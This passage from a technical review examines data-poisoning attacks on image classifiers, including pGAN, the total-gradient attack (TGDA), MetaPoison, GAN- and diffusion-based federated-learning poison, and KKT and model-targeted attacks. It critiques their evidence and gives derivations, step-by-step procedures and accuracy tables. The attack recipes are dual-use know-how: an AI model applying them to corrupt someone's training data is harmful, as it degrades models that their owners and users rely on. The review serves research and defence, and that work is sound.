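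The MNIST generator has layers of 100, 784, 1,024 and 784 units, or about 1.7 million weights. A 3% budget contains 988,000 pixel values, so at this budget the attacker has more numbers to optimize with a GAN than by optimizing the pixels directly. Once trained, though, the GAN can keep producing poison, as an autoencoder can.

Small values of λ work badly, even when they match the share of poison the attacker can actually inject. In the combined objective, the discriminator's gradient has weight α and the gradient of the classifier's loss has weight (1 − α)λ. With α = 0.1 and λ = 3%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.027, so the generator mostly learns to avoid detection. With λ = 45% they are 0.1 and 0.405, and the classifier's gradient dominates. The published pseudocode leaves λ out of the generator's step, so there λ affects the generator only through what the classifier has learned from the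 poison. In tests that replaced 20% of the victim's data, generators trained with a small λ did less damage. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore set λ to nine-tenths of the chosen class's share of the data, a little under half in a two-class problem. This gives the classifier's gradient enough weight, but the generator then learns against a classifier trained on far more poison than an attacker with a budget of a few percent could supply.

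Deciding when to stop training is also harder than with an ordinary GAN. Poison has to differ somewhat from genuine data to do harm, so the discriminator's accuracy should stay above 50%. The attacker therefore cannot use a fall to 50% as the signal to stop.

### High loss on the poison is a poor measure of damage

A more basic weakness of the objective $W$ is that only its first term, the loss on the poison itself, depends on the generator. The generator therefore learns to make images whose labels the current classifier gets wrong. The attacker wants training on those images to make the classifier get clean images wrong. But the generator's update holds the classifier's weights fixed, so the gradient does not account for how the poison would change them.

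Any good classifier has a high loss on an image of a 3 labelled 5, but a large network can memorize that one image and still classify other 3s correctly. When Lu and colleagues added mislabelled images to MNIST at a 3% budget, accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points for a fully connected network and 0.01 for a convolutional network. They also found that their own attack stopped working on networks when its objective was the victim's training loss instead of its validation loss.

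The discriminator, which pGAN added to hide the poison, probably makes up for some of this. An image that passes for a 5 and still has a high loss is likely to lie near the border between 3s and 5s. Some real digits lie there too, so a classifier that adjusts to the poison may also classify them differently, in which case the discriminator helps to make the poison harmful.

### Telling 3s from 5s

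For the main experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a new fully connected network on 1,000 images, 500 of each digit. The poison replaced genuine 5s, which kept the classes balanced. A filter, trained on another 500 trusted images per digit, removed suspected outliers before training. For each value of α, they made five generators and tested each one in ten independent runs.

The most damaging setting was α = 0.1, which raised the error from 2.5% to more than 12% when 40% of the training set was poisoned. But 40% of this training set is 400 images, which leaves only 100 genuine 5s. This poisoning budget equals 67% of the remaining clean data.

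Removing 400 genuine 5s could do harm by itself, and the experiment has no control trained only on the remaining 600 images. The type of error still suggests that the poison was the main cause. A shortage of 5s would normally make a classifier miss more of them, but pGAN mainly made it misclassify 3s as 5s.

The attack also did more damage than a label-flipping method meant to avoid detection by changing the labels only of images that already resemble the other class. That method raised both kinds of error. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare pGAN with unrestricted label flipping, because they expected unrestricted flipping to do more damage when nobody filters the data. The survey by Ramirez and colleagues presents this expectation as a result.

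The same design worked less well on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The task was to tell sneakers from ankle boots, and the poison was labeled "ankle boot". The clean error was 4.75%, higher than on the digits, but poison raised it by less, so a higher clean error does not necessarily make a task easier to poison. The generated pictures looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, and even some genuine pictures are hard to assign to either class.

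### The outlier test

The filter in these experiments scores an image by its distance to its five nearest neighbours among 20 randomly chosen trusted images with the same label. Muñoz-González and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 5% of genuine images, or 10% in a stricter version. For every α of at least 0.1, the filter rejected a smaller proportion of the poison than of the genuine images, because the generator concentrates on typical shapes while real handwriting includes odd, badly formed digits.

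This is good evidence against filters that look for unusual images, but the filter tested was not demanding. It rejected little of the poison even at α = 0, when the generator was not rewarded for imitating genuine data. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that 3s and 5s are so alike that a generated 3 still lies close to the genuine 5s. Pixel distances may be too crude to separate these two digits, regardless of what the discriminator contributes.

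### Larger training sets and all ten digits

In another test, Muñoz-González and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 20% and increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images, close to the 11,552 that MNIST contains for these two digits. The gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier shrank as the training set grew, which they attributed to models being more stable when trained on more data.

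PoisonSVM and the back-gradient attack had weakened in the same way, possibly in part because both place their points one at a time. That explanation does not apply to pGAN, because all of its poison comes from a single trained generator. The result makes it more likely that large training sets are inherently harder to poison.

The last experiment used all ten digits and a victim trained on 10,000 images. The generator still trained against a classifier for 3s and 5s only, to make the victim classify 3s as 5s. At 4% poison, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall error rose only slightly. The victim's accuracy on 3s fell by up to 11 points. Since 3s make up about a tenth of the test images, an 11-point drop lowers overall accuracy by roughly 1.1 points if the other digits are unaffected.

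The poison was also concentrated in one class. The 4% amounted to 400 images, all labeled 5, in a data set with only about 900 genuine 5s. Poison therefore made up about a third of the images with that label if it was added to the genuine ones, or nearly half if it replaced some of them. The attack worked against one pair of digits but was weak as an availability attack, because even misreading every 3 would have lowered the victim's overall accuracy by only about ten points.

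### The 3% retest

Lu and colleagues later tested pGAN on all ten digits with 42,000 clean training images and a 3% budget. The table shows the accuracy drops, in percentage points, from pGAN and from the same number of mislabelled images.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after pGAN | Drop, pGAN | Drop, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.83% | 2.52 | 1.52 |
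| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 96.95% | 1.09 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.39% | 0.74 | 0.01 |

With no defense in use, pGAN did more damage than flipped labels on all three models, the reverse of what Muñoz-González and colleagues had expected. They may have had in mind a more careful choice of labels than the fixed rule used here, which replaces each digit with ten minus itself. But on the two networks the difference is so large that the shape of the poison must matter, not just its false or doubtful labels.

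The drops in accuracy are small in absolute terms but larger relative to the errors the models already made. On the convolutional network, 1,260 poisoned images caused 74 additional mistakes among 10,000 test images, raising the error rate from 0.87% to 1.61%. Filtering out the training images with the highest loss hardly changed pGAN's results. The total-gradient attack (TGDA) achieved larger drops than pGAN on all three models.

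### Clean labels and invisible noise

In *CLPA*, Zhao and Lao (2022) used a GAN to make clean-label poison for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. Every trained classifier gets some ordinary images wrong, and they treat these images as "natural poisoned data". They first obtain a GAN that generates realistic images, using BigGAN, a large existing generator, for ImageNet. They then adjust this GAN with a triplet loss, which pulls an example towards one reference and pushes it away from another, so that the GAN's output resembles the naturally misclassified images.

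Zhao and Lao report that the poison looks plausible to people, works on several types of model and gets past a defense based on singular value decomposition, which looks for directions in the data along which poisoned examples stand out. They present CLPA as the first clean-label availability attack, although DeepConfuse had already kept the labels correct while altering every image. The premise is also open to question, because an image that a classifier gets wrong but whose label is right may be the kind of difficult example that improves the next model. Poison of this sort, like pGAN's, has to do more than fool an existing classifier.

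In some other GAN-like methods, the attacker changes existing images. ShortcutGen, from *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (van Vlijmen, 2022), trains a generator against a discriminator with random initial weights. The generator learns to put misleading patterns from the discriminator into images as error-minimizing noise. ShortcutGen does not need labels, and it is competitive with DeepConfuse but faster and simpler to train. However, *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out that existing attacks of this kind assume that 100% of the training data is poisoned.

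DeepPoison, which Ramirez and colleagues describe, comes closer in poisoning budget. It uses one generator and two discriminators, and reaches an attack success rate of up to 91.74% on face images with 7% of the samples poisoned. However, this rate doesn't measure the fall in overall accuracy.

### GANs in federated learning

Much of the later work on GAN-made poison concerns federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the copies and sends the average back for another round. The server has no access to the training images, so it can only look for suspicious models. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which GAN-made images of grapevines degraded a shared classifier even early in training.

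*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed an attack called VagueGAN. An ordinary GAN would give a malicious client realistic images, which do little harm. VagueGAN limits the discriminator by a factor κ between 0 and 1, so the generator improves less and produces vague, noisy images. A larger κ makes the poison noisier and more harmful, but also easier to detect. κ plays a similar role to α in pGAN, but VagueGAN has no classifier in its objective. It relies on noise and does not search for the images that would most harm the victim model.

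The malicious client generates one poisoned image for each real one, keeps the label and discards its original data, so all of its training data is poisoned. The poisoned share across the whole system depends on how many clients the attacker controls. If one client in ten is malicious and all hold equal amounts of data, λ is 10% and ε is about 11%. The attacker also sends a new poisoned model in every round for which the server selects its client, while a pGAN attacker supplies data only once. Accuracy drops in the two settings are therefore not comparable, even at the same budget.

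VagueGAN's output is too uniform. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on GAN-made data are recognizably consistent, and built a defense that detects this consistency by tracking each client's models over time. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. This random process makes the poison more varied. In experiments on five data sets, with seven attacks and eleven defenses, PCDM lowered the shared model's accuracy more than earlier attacks did and produced fewer statistical anomalies.

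The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) still lists GANs as a current means of attack. The attacker trains a GAN to imitate other participants' data, then sends the server scaled-up updates based on the result. Scaling gives the poison more weight than its share of the data would, but an attacker who can only add images to a training set cannot do this.

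## Poisoning as a leader-follower game: the total-gradient attack

The pGAN generator learns from a classifier whose weights stay fixed while the generator updates, so its gradient leaves out how training on the poison would change those weights. Lu and colleagues built their attack on this missing effect, using a framework from economics. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which a leader firm chooses first and a follower firm responds after seeing that choice.

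Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price equals 12 minus their combined output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. A firm that moves first can earn more by producing 6. The other firm's best response is then to produce 3, so the price is 3 and the leader earns 18. A leader who treated the follower's output as fixed at 3 would expect to earn more by cutting back to 4.5. That would be a mistake, because the follower would respond to the cut by producing more.

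In a poisoning attack, the attacker leads by choosing the poison $x$, and the victim follows by training weights $w$ on the mixed data. The victim wants a low training loss, $f(x, w) = L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$, while the attacker wants a high loss on clean validation images, $\ell(w) = L(D_v, w)$. This is the same bilevel problem as before in different notation, with $w_*(x)$ for the weights the victim reaches given poison $x$. Lu and colleagues prefer to call it a game because that emphasizes the order of moves, which they reversed in one experiment. Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla had already treated a learner and an adversary as Stackelberg players in 2009, but their adversary altered the whole training set and searched for its move with a genetic algorithm, which suits neural networks less well than gradient methods do.

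Most earlier research on learning in games dealt with players who move simultaneously, according to *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019). Players who move in sequence and have different losses need a different algorithm. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) points out that if each player follows the gradient of its own loss, the solution of the game may not be a resting point. In the example of the two firms, 6 is the leader's best choice, but a leader who ignored the follower's response would move away from it. The leader should instead use the total gradient, a derivative that includes this response.

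### Deriving the total gradient

The inverse-Hessian formula for a single poisoned point came from the condition that the training gradient is zero once the victim has finished training. The same condition, $\nabla_w f(x, w_*(x)) = 0$, gives the victim's response to a whole set of poison:

$$\frac{dw_*}{dx} = -(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1} (\nabla_{wx} f)^\top$$

Here $\nabla_{ww} f$ is the Hessian of the training loss. The matrix $\nabla_{wx} f$ holds the mixed second derivatives, with a row for each coordinate of the poison and a column for each weight. The chain rule then combines the victim's response with the gradient of the validation loss:

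$$D = -\nabla_{wx} f \cdot (\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1} \cdot \nabla_w \ell$$

The general formula also contains the plain gradient $\nabla_x \ell$, which is zero in this game.

A model with one weight and one poisoned number shows how this works. Let the clean data pull the weight towards 0 and the poison pull it towards $x$ with strength ε:

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2} w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \varepsilon (w - x)^2, \qquad \ell = \tfrac{1}{2} w^2$$

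With ε = 0.03 and $x = 10$, the training gradient is zero at $w_* = 0.3/1.03 \approx 0.291$. The Hessian is 1.03, the mixed derivative is −0.03 and the validation gradient is 0.291, so

$$D = -(-0.03) \cdot \frac{1}{1.03} \cdot 0.291 \approx 0.0085$$

Unlike the plain gradient, the total gradient shows that increasing $x$ helps the attacker. Raising $x$ from 10 to 11 and retraining increases the validation loss by 0.0089, slightly more than the total gradient of 0.0085 because the loss is curved.

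The same example shows why the victim has to respond before the attacker moves again. If the victim is still at its clean solution, $w = 0$, the validation gradient is zero and so is $D$. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes $w$ to 0.03, about a tenth of the way to $w_*$. After 20 steps, $w$ has covered 89% of the distance and $D$ has risen to 0.0075.

### Avoiding the inverse

As with influence functions, the attacker does not need the whole inverse, only one vector, $v = (\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1} \nabla_w \ell$. To find it, Lu and colleagues use the method that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization*, applied to GANs and other two-player problems. It treats $v$ as the unknown in a system of linear equations:

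$$\nabla_{ww} f \cdot v = \nabla_w \ell$$

The method, conjugate gradient, solves this system using only products of the Hessian with a vector. Automatic differentiation can calculate such a product without building the matrix, by differentiating twice:

$$\nabla_{ww} f \cdot u = \nabla_w \big( \nabla_w f \cdot u \big)$$

The first differentiation gives the ordinary gradient. The second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with the fixed vector $u$. Because this dot product is a single number, time and memory grow in proportion to the number of weights instead of its square.

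Conjugate gradient starts from $v = 0$ and keeps track of the residual $r = \nabla_w \ell - \nabla_{ww} f \cdot v$, the part of the equation that $v$ does not yet satisfy. Each step moves $v$ along a search direction $p$ by the amount

$$\frac{r \cdot r}{p \cdot (\nabla_{ww} f \cdot p)}$$

It then updates the residual and picks a new direction that does not undo the earlier steps. An exact answer could take as many steps as there are weights, but an approximate one takes far fewer. Zhang and colleagues used between 8 and 32 steps in their GAN experiments.

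Once the attacker has $v$, one more differentiation gives the gradient for all the poison together, because $D = -\nabla_x(\nabla_w f \cdot v)$ with $v$ held fixed. Finding $v$ takes most of the computation, and that work is the same for one poisoned image as for a thousand. The total-gradient attack differs from Koh and Liang's method mainly in applying the formula repeatedly to a whole set of poison while the victim is still training.

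The back-gradient attack differentiates through a fixed number of training steps instead. Lu and colleagues describe total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) as the limit of that approach as the number of steps goes to infinity. For a bowl-shaped loss, differentiating through $k$ steps with learning rate β captures a fraction $1 - (1 - \beta h)^k$ of the victim's full response in a direction with curvature $h$. At a learning rate of 0.1, two steps capture 20% of the response in the example above, where $h = 1.03$, but only 0.2% where $h = 0.01$. A short calculation therefore misses most of the response in flat directions, where poison can move the weights furthest.

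### Is the inverse meaningful for a network?

The derivation assumes that the training gradient is zero and that the Hessian is invertible. The first assumption is false during the attack because the poison keeps changing and the victim takes only a few steps between changes. The formula then approximates how the victim would respond if its loss were a convex quadratic with the curvature measured at the current weights.

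The second assumption is also doubtful. A large network usually has directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the loss. The Hessian is close to zero along these directions, so its inverse is very large or does not exist. In other directions the loss may curve downwards, which reverses the sign of the estimated response. Conjugate gradient can also break down, because the denominator in its step may no longer be positive.

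Koh and Liang damped the Hessian by adding a constant to its diagonal, which helps with both problems if the constant is large enough. But a very large constant makes the Hessian's own contribution negligible, and the result is then proportional to the one-step approximation of Yang and colleagues, which uses the learning rate in place of the inverse. The calculation therefore reflects less of the victim's long-run response as the attacker adds more damping.

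Recent theory fills only part of this gap. *On Second-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) assumes that the follower's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) covers Hessians with no inverse, which the standard theorem does not, but it requires a weaker form of convexity that the losses of deep networks also lack.

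*Select-then-differentiate* (2026) comes closer to the case of a neural network, whose training can end at many different solutions. If the training process selects one of them and the loss has a suitable shape near its minima, a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions where that is possible, can replace the inverse. However, this describes the response for only one route through training, and the victim's random starting weights may lead it along another.

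The convergence results of Zhang and colleagues are also local, so they apply only if the algorithm starts near a solution. Their main theorems cover zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, but the attacker and victim here optimize different loss functions. Basu and colleagues found that common ways of approximating products with the inverse Hessian, such as random sampling, are inaccurate in deep networks.

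These are good reasons to doubt that $D$ is an accurate gradient, but they do not cast doubt on the damage that Lu and colleagues measured. The victim in the final test trains from scratch with ordinary gradient descent, so an inaccurate $D$ can only make the attacker's search less efficient. If anything, a more accurate gradient could produce stronger poison.

### The attack step by step

Lu and colleagues optimize a generator instead of individual images, which means that the total gradient acts on the generator's weights θ. The whole attack runs as follows:

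1. Train a surrogate of the victim on clean data, and train an autoencoder to reproduce the training images.
2. Take the first 3% of the training images, 1,260 on MNIST, and feed each one into the autoencoder together with its label. The output images, with their original labels, are the initial poison.
3. Calculate the total gradient of the validation loss with respect to θ, and take one step of size 0.01 to increase that loss.
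4. Train the surrogate for 20 steps on the clean data and the new poison, with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from its current weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 200 epochs.
6. Generate the final poison and test it on a newly trained model.

The autoencoder for MNIST has three fully connected layers, and the one for CIFAR-10 has three convolutional layers followed by three that enlarge the image again. The running time does not grow with the budget, because the generator stays the same size. Earlier attacks of this kind usually flipped the labels and then optimized the images without using the label as an input. TGDA does not change the labels, but the autoencoder can use them when it modifies each image.

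The objective doesn't penalize large changes to an image. The poison stays realistic only to the extent that the autoencoder, which starts out copying its input, keeps doing so. This seems to be enough for the two neural networks on MNIST, where the poisoned digits look very similar to the originals, but the poison for logistic regression is visibly different. Lu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may not be expressive enough to make extremely strong poison against neural networks. If so, the small changes partly reflect the attack's weakness, not just its stealth.

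They also tried two related algorithms. One, gradient descent Newton, trains the victim with steps that use the inverse Hessian, and in theory converges faster than TGDA when curvature varies a lot between directions. But TGDA was the most effective of the three in preliminary experiments.

### Older attacks under the same conditions

To compare TGDA with earlier work, Lu and colleagues gave every attack the full training set, all ten classes and a budget of 3%. The comparison on MNIST includes label flips, the back-gradient attack and two attacks designed for convex models.

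The min-max attack, introduced by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang in 2017, treats poisoning as a zero-sum game in which the attacker adds points that maximize the training loss and the victim tries to minimize it. An improved version by the same researchers first obtains a bad model, usually by training on data with many flipped labels. It then looks for points with high loss on the current model but low loss on the bad one, because fitting them should push training towards the bad model.

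The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points, with the attack's running time in brackets. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Min-max | Improved min-max | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 (0 h) | 2.55 (0.7 h) | 2.79 (19 h) | 2.53 (27 h) | 2.79 (1.1 h) |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 (0 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 1.50 (15 h) |
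| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 (0 h) | −0.42 (63 h) | 0.06 (246 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

TGDA ties with the improved min-max attack on logistic regression, but on the two networks it does at least four times as much damage as the next best attack in the table. pGAN, which is not in the table, comes closer to TGDA.

The back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, or nine extra mistakes on 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. (The published accuracies imply a drop of 0.11 points, but the difference is negligible.) TGDA caused 111 extra mistakes after 75 hours.

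TGDA was at least ten times faster than the back-gradient attack on all three models. The improved min-max attack took only three to five times as long as TGDA on the networks, and plain min-max was slightly faster than TGDA, so Lu and colleagues' description of TGDA as at least ten times faster than earlier attacks does not hold for all of them. TGDA beats the slower attacks partly because it optimizes all the poison points together, whereas the three older optimization attacks place points one at a time and ran on their original code.

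Strangely, adding the min-max attack's poisoned images cut the convolutional network's mistakes from 87 to 45. Lu and colleagues do not explain this in detail.

They conclude from the table that networks resist poisoning better than logistic regression, and that the convolutional network resists it best. That is right in percentage points, but the order reverses if one counts mistakes relative to the clean model, because the stronger models made fewer mistakes to begin with. TGDA increased the number of mistakes by 36% for logistic regression, 77% for the fully connected network and 128% for the convolutional network. A user who depends on a 99% accurate model might care more about the relative increase, because mistakes more than doubled.

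### CIFAR-10 and MetaPoison

The back-gradient attack required too much computation to run on CIFAR-10, so Lu and colleagues instead compared TGDA with MetaPoison, an attack designed to make a network misclassify one chosen image.

*MetaPoison* (2020) differentiates through only two training steps, while earlier work on deep networks used 60 to 200. To compensate, it averages the result over 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage of training, so that the poison does not depend too heavily on one set of weights. With 60 updates to the poison, this takes 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one GPU.

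Lu and colleagues kept the two steps, 24 surrogates and 60 updates, and used the method to attack overall accuracy with 3% poison.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Drop, label flips | Drop, MetaPoison | Drop, TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 (35 h) | 4.29 (42 h) |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 (108 h) | 5.54 (162 h) |

For the small network, the accuracy published for MetaPoison implies a drop of 1.30 points, slightly more than the 1.13 in the table. TGDA still did over three times as much damage. Lu and colleagues attribute MetaPoison's weaker results to its original purpose as a targeted attack. Two training steps may also be too few to show how the victim will eventually respond. The experiment does not test these explanations separately. On ResNet-18, MetaPoison still did much more harm than the same number of flipped labels.

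Running TGDA directly on ResNet-18 would have taken too much computation, so Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran a separate attack on each, using eight GPUs. If the parts were equal, each run had about 4,375 clean images and made about 131 poisoned ones. Together, the eight separately optimized sets of poison still worked against a victim trained on all the data. This is somewhat surprising because poisoning tends to get harder as the training set grows. It is unclear whether MetaPoison used as many GPUs, so the running times may not be directly comparable.

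TGDA lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and Lu and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be harder to poison. Again, the comparison depends on whether we measure the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. TGDA roughly doubled the error rate of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from 5.05% to 10.59%, much as it did for the convolutional network on MNIST. The small CIFAR-10 network already had an error rate of about 31%, and its number of errors rose by only 14%.

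### Which parts of the attack matter

Lu and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time on MNIST. The accuracy drops below are for the same 3% budget, and they varied the number of steps on the first two models only.

| Version of the attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 1 attacker step, 20 victim steps | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
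| Victim moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Attacker maximizes training loss (zero-sum) | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Autoencoder without pretraining | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Cold start | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 1 attacker step, 0 victim steps | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
| 1 attacker step, 1 victim step | 2.38 | 1.01 | – |
| 20 attacker steps, 1 victim step | 3.06 | 1.71 | – |
| 20 attacker steps, 20 victim steps | 2.57 | 1.19 | – |

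The choice of loss matters most. The zero-sum version does almost no damage even to logistic regression. In the one-weight example, the poison contributes 1.414 of the training loss of 1.456 at $w_*$. An attacker who maximizes the total is therefore rewarded mostly for poison that the model fits badly, which is also the problem with pGAN.

The zero-sum numbers for the two networks are identical to those of the min-max attack in the earlier comparison. They may come from the same runs, in which case the two tables together provide only one piece of evidence against the zero-sum approach.

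Reversing the order of moves reduced the damage on every model, and more than halved it on the convolutional network. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that a victim is safer if it acts before the attacker, even without a specific defense. A more cautious reading is that poison works better if the attacker prepares for the victim's response. Moving first is an advantage in this game, and in practice the attacker usually has to move first, since people train a model after collecting the data.

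Pretraining the autoencoder also made a large difference. Without it, the poison no longer looked like digits, and the drop on logistic regression shrank from 2.79 points to 0.26. Lu and colleagues conclude that the poison needs to resemble the clean data. But pretraining also gives the attacker's search a better starting point, and an autoencoder that starts from random weights may not have trained long enough to find good poison. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to reward a pretrained autoencoder for making unusual images.

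If the surrogate never trains on the poison, the attack achieves almost nothing, as the one-weight example would suggest. One surrogate step per attacker step is enough for most of the damage, probably because the surrogate keeps its weights between rounds, so its small responses add up.

The strongest version takes 20 attacker steps for each victim step, but it needs ten times as much computation as the standard version because a total-gradient step takes far more computation than an ordinary training step. TGDA can therefore do more damage than the headline results show. However, taking 20 steps for both players did less harm than the standard version, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

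In the cold-start version, the surrogate returns to its clean weights before responding to each change in the poison. This version was less effective on all three models. The surrogate has little time to move away from the clean solution before each reset, so it may poorly approximate where full training would end. Like the real victim, the cold-start surrogate does not train on earlier versions of the poison, but neither version imitates the victim closely, because the victim starts from random weights.

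### Larger budgets and the remaining gap

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, a later paper by Lu, Kamath and Yu, reports TGDA's results for larger budgets. It also adds experiments on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small training photographs, with a ResNet-34 as the victim model.

| Data set and victim | Clean accuracy | Drop, ε = 3% | Drop, ε = 10% | Drop, ε = 100% |
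|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |

TGDA does more damage per poisoned image at small budgets than at large ones. Raising the budget from 3% to 100% requires 33 times as many poisoned images but increases the accuracy drops only three- to fourfold. Even when half of the training data is poison, the convolutional network on MNIST is still right more than 94% of the time. An attacker therefore cannot ruin a network just by adding more TGDA poison.

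Lu and colleagues name two main limitations. The attack still takes a lot of computation for deeper networks and for data sets as large as ImageNet. They would also like the accuracy drop to be far larger than the poison budget, which seems possible in simpler statistical problems. With a 3% budget, TGDA lowers accuracy by between 3 and 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 3 on MNIST. These results assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and that nobody filters the data.

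The later paper, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggests that TGDA is not limited by how much it changes the model. It measured the distance between the victim's weights and the clean model's, relative to the size of the clean weights. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the weights changed by 74% and accuracy fell by 1.11 points. When the attacker edited the weights directly, a change limited to 50% lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Some of the change after retraining may not come from the poison, because two training runs on slightly different data can drift apart anyway. Even so, there are much worse models within the same distance of the clean one, and TGDA's poison does not lead training to them.

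## Gradient canceling: poison that holds training at a chosen bad model

TGDA looks for harmful poison and accepts whatever bad model training then produces. An attacker can instead pick a bad model first and then look for poison that makes training stop there. Because the target weights are fixed in advance, the attacker doesn't have to predict how training will respond to every change in the poison. That prediction took up most of the computation in TGDA and earlier attacks.

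### The KKT attack

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used this approach against linear classifiers. They called the chosen weights decoy parameters, though target parameters is now the more common name. Write $w_{tar}$ for the target. For training to end there, the gradients of all the clean and poisoned examples, measured at the target, must add up to zero:

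$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_w \ell(x, y;\, w_{tar}) + \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla_w \ell(x_p, y_p;\, w_{tar}) = 0$$

This is a KKT condition, like those used in PoisonSVM, and it gives the attack its name. If the loss is strictly convex, only one set of weights can satisfy it, and those weights are the minimum that training finds. The first sum is constant because neither the clean data nor the target changes. The attacker therefore adjusts the poison to minimize the length of the total, without retraining a model or inverting a Hessian.

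Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also proved that, against a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, copies of just two poisoned points, one per class, can achieve anything that the same number of different points could. The attacker then only has to choose the two points and how many copies of each to add.

A good target has a high test error but only a moderate loss on the clean data. If the clean loss is too high, a few percent of poison cannot stop training from moving to a better model. To find candidates, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang added copies of test examples with flipped labels to the clean data and trained a model on the mixture. They varied the number of copies and the choice of examples, ran the attack with each resulting model as the target, and kept the most damaging result. Their attacker therefore knew the test set, unlike the attackers in most later work.

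On a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails, 3% poison raised the error from 2.9% to 22.5%, even with defenses that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while an attack based on influence functions took 286 minutes. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also noticed that aiming at a very bad model and falling short sometimes did more harm than reaching a milder target exactly.

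### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, built the poison gradually. In each round, their attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, giving weights $w_t$. The attacker then adds the example with the largest value of

$$\ell(x, y;\, w_t) - \ell(x, y;\, w_{tar})$$

As in the improved min-max attack, training on such an example should bring the current model closer to the target. Suya and colleagues proved that, for convex losses with suitable regularization, the largest such difference over all possible examples shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log T)/T$ after $T$ poisoned points. The attacker can stop at any time, whereas the KKT attack requires fixing the budget in advance.

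In tests on telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, a label-flipping attack needed 6,510 points to give a support vector machine an error of about 5%. With the resulting model as its target, the new attack needed 1,737 points, still 13% of the 13,007 clean images. It did about as well as the KKT attack on support vector machines and much better on logistic regression, where the KKT attack's optimization problem is no longer convex. With 3,907 points and a target of 15% error, the new attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 99.1% to 87.1%, while the KKT attack reduced it only to 97.1%.

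Suya and colleagues also tried the attack on a small fully connected network, aiming to make it misread one of the two digits. At first the results varied widely with the network's initial weights and the order of the training batches, so they trained on all the data at once and gave every model the same initial weights. Even then, adding more than half as much poison as clean data lowered accuracy on the chosen digit by less than 2%.

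The attack began to work when the poison consisted only of real images with wrong labels. It also beat random label flipping when the victim started from weights unknown to the attacker, but it became weaker and much less consistent. It remained erratic on convolutional networks. A network can therefore be hard to steer towards a target even when the attacker retrains it after every added point.

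### Finding a target bad enough to be useful

Both attacks took their target models from label flipping, which produces poor targets for deep networks. Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled MNIST images as there were clean ones, a budget of 100%. This lowered the accuracy of their fully connected network by only 0.10 percentage points and of their convolutional network by 0.07, so even poison that reproduced these models perfectly would hardly lower the victim's accuracy.

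The drops are surprisingly small if the experiment used the same fixed relabelling rule as the paper's other MNIST tests. Under that rule, most digits would have carried the right label and one particular wrong label equally often. Random wrong labels would better explain the result, because the right label would be nine times as common as any single wrong one.

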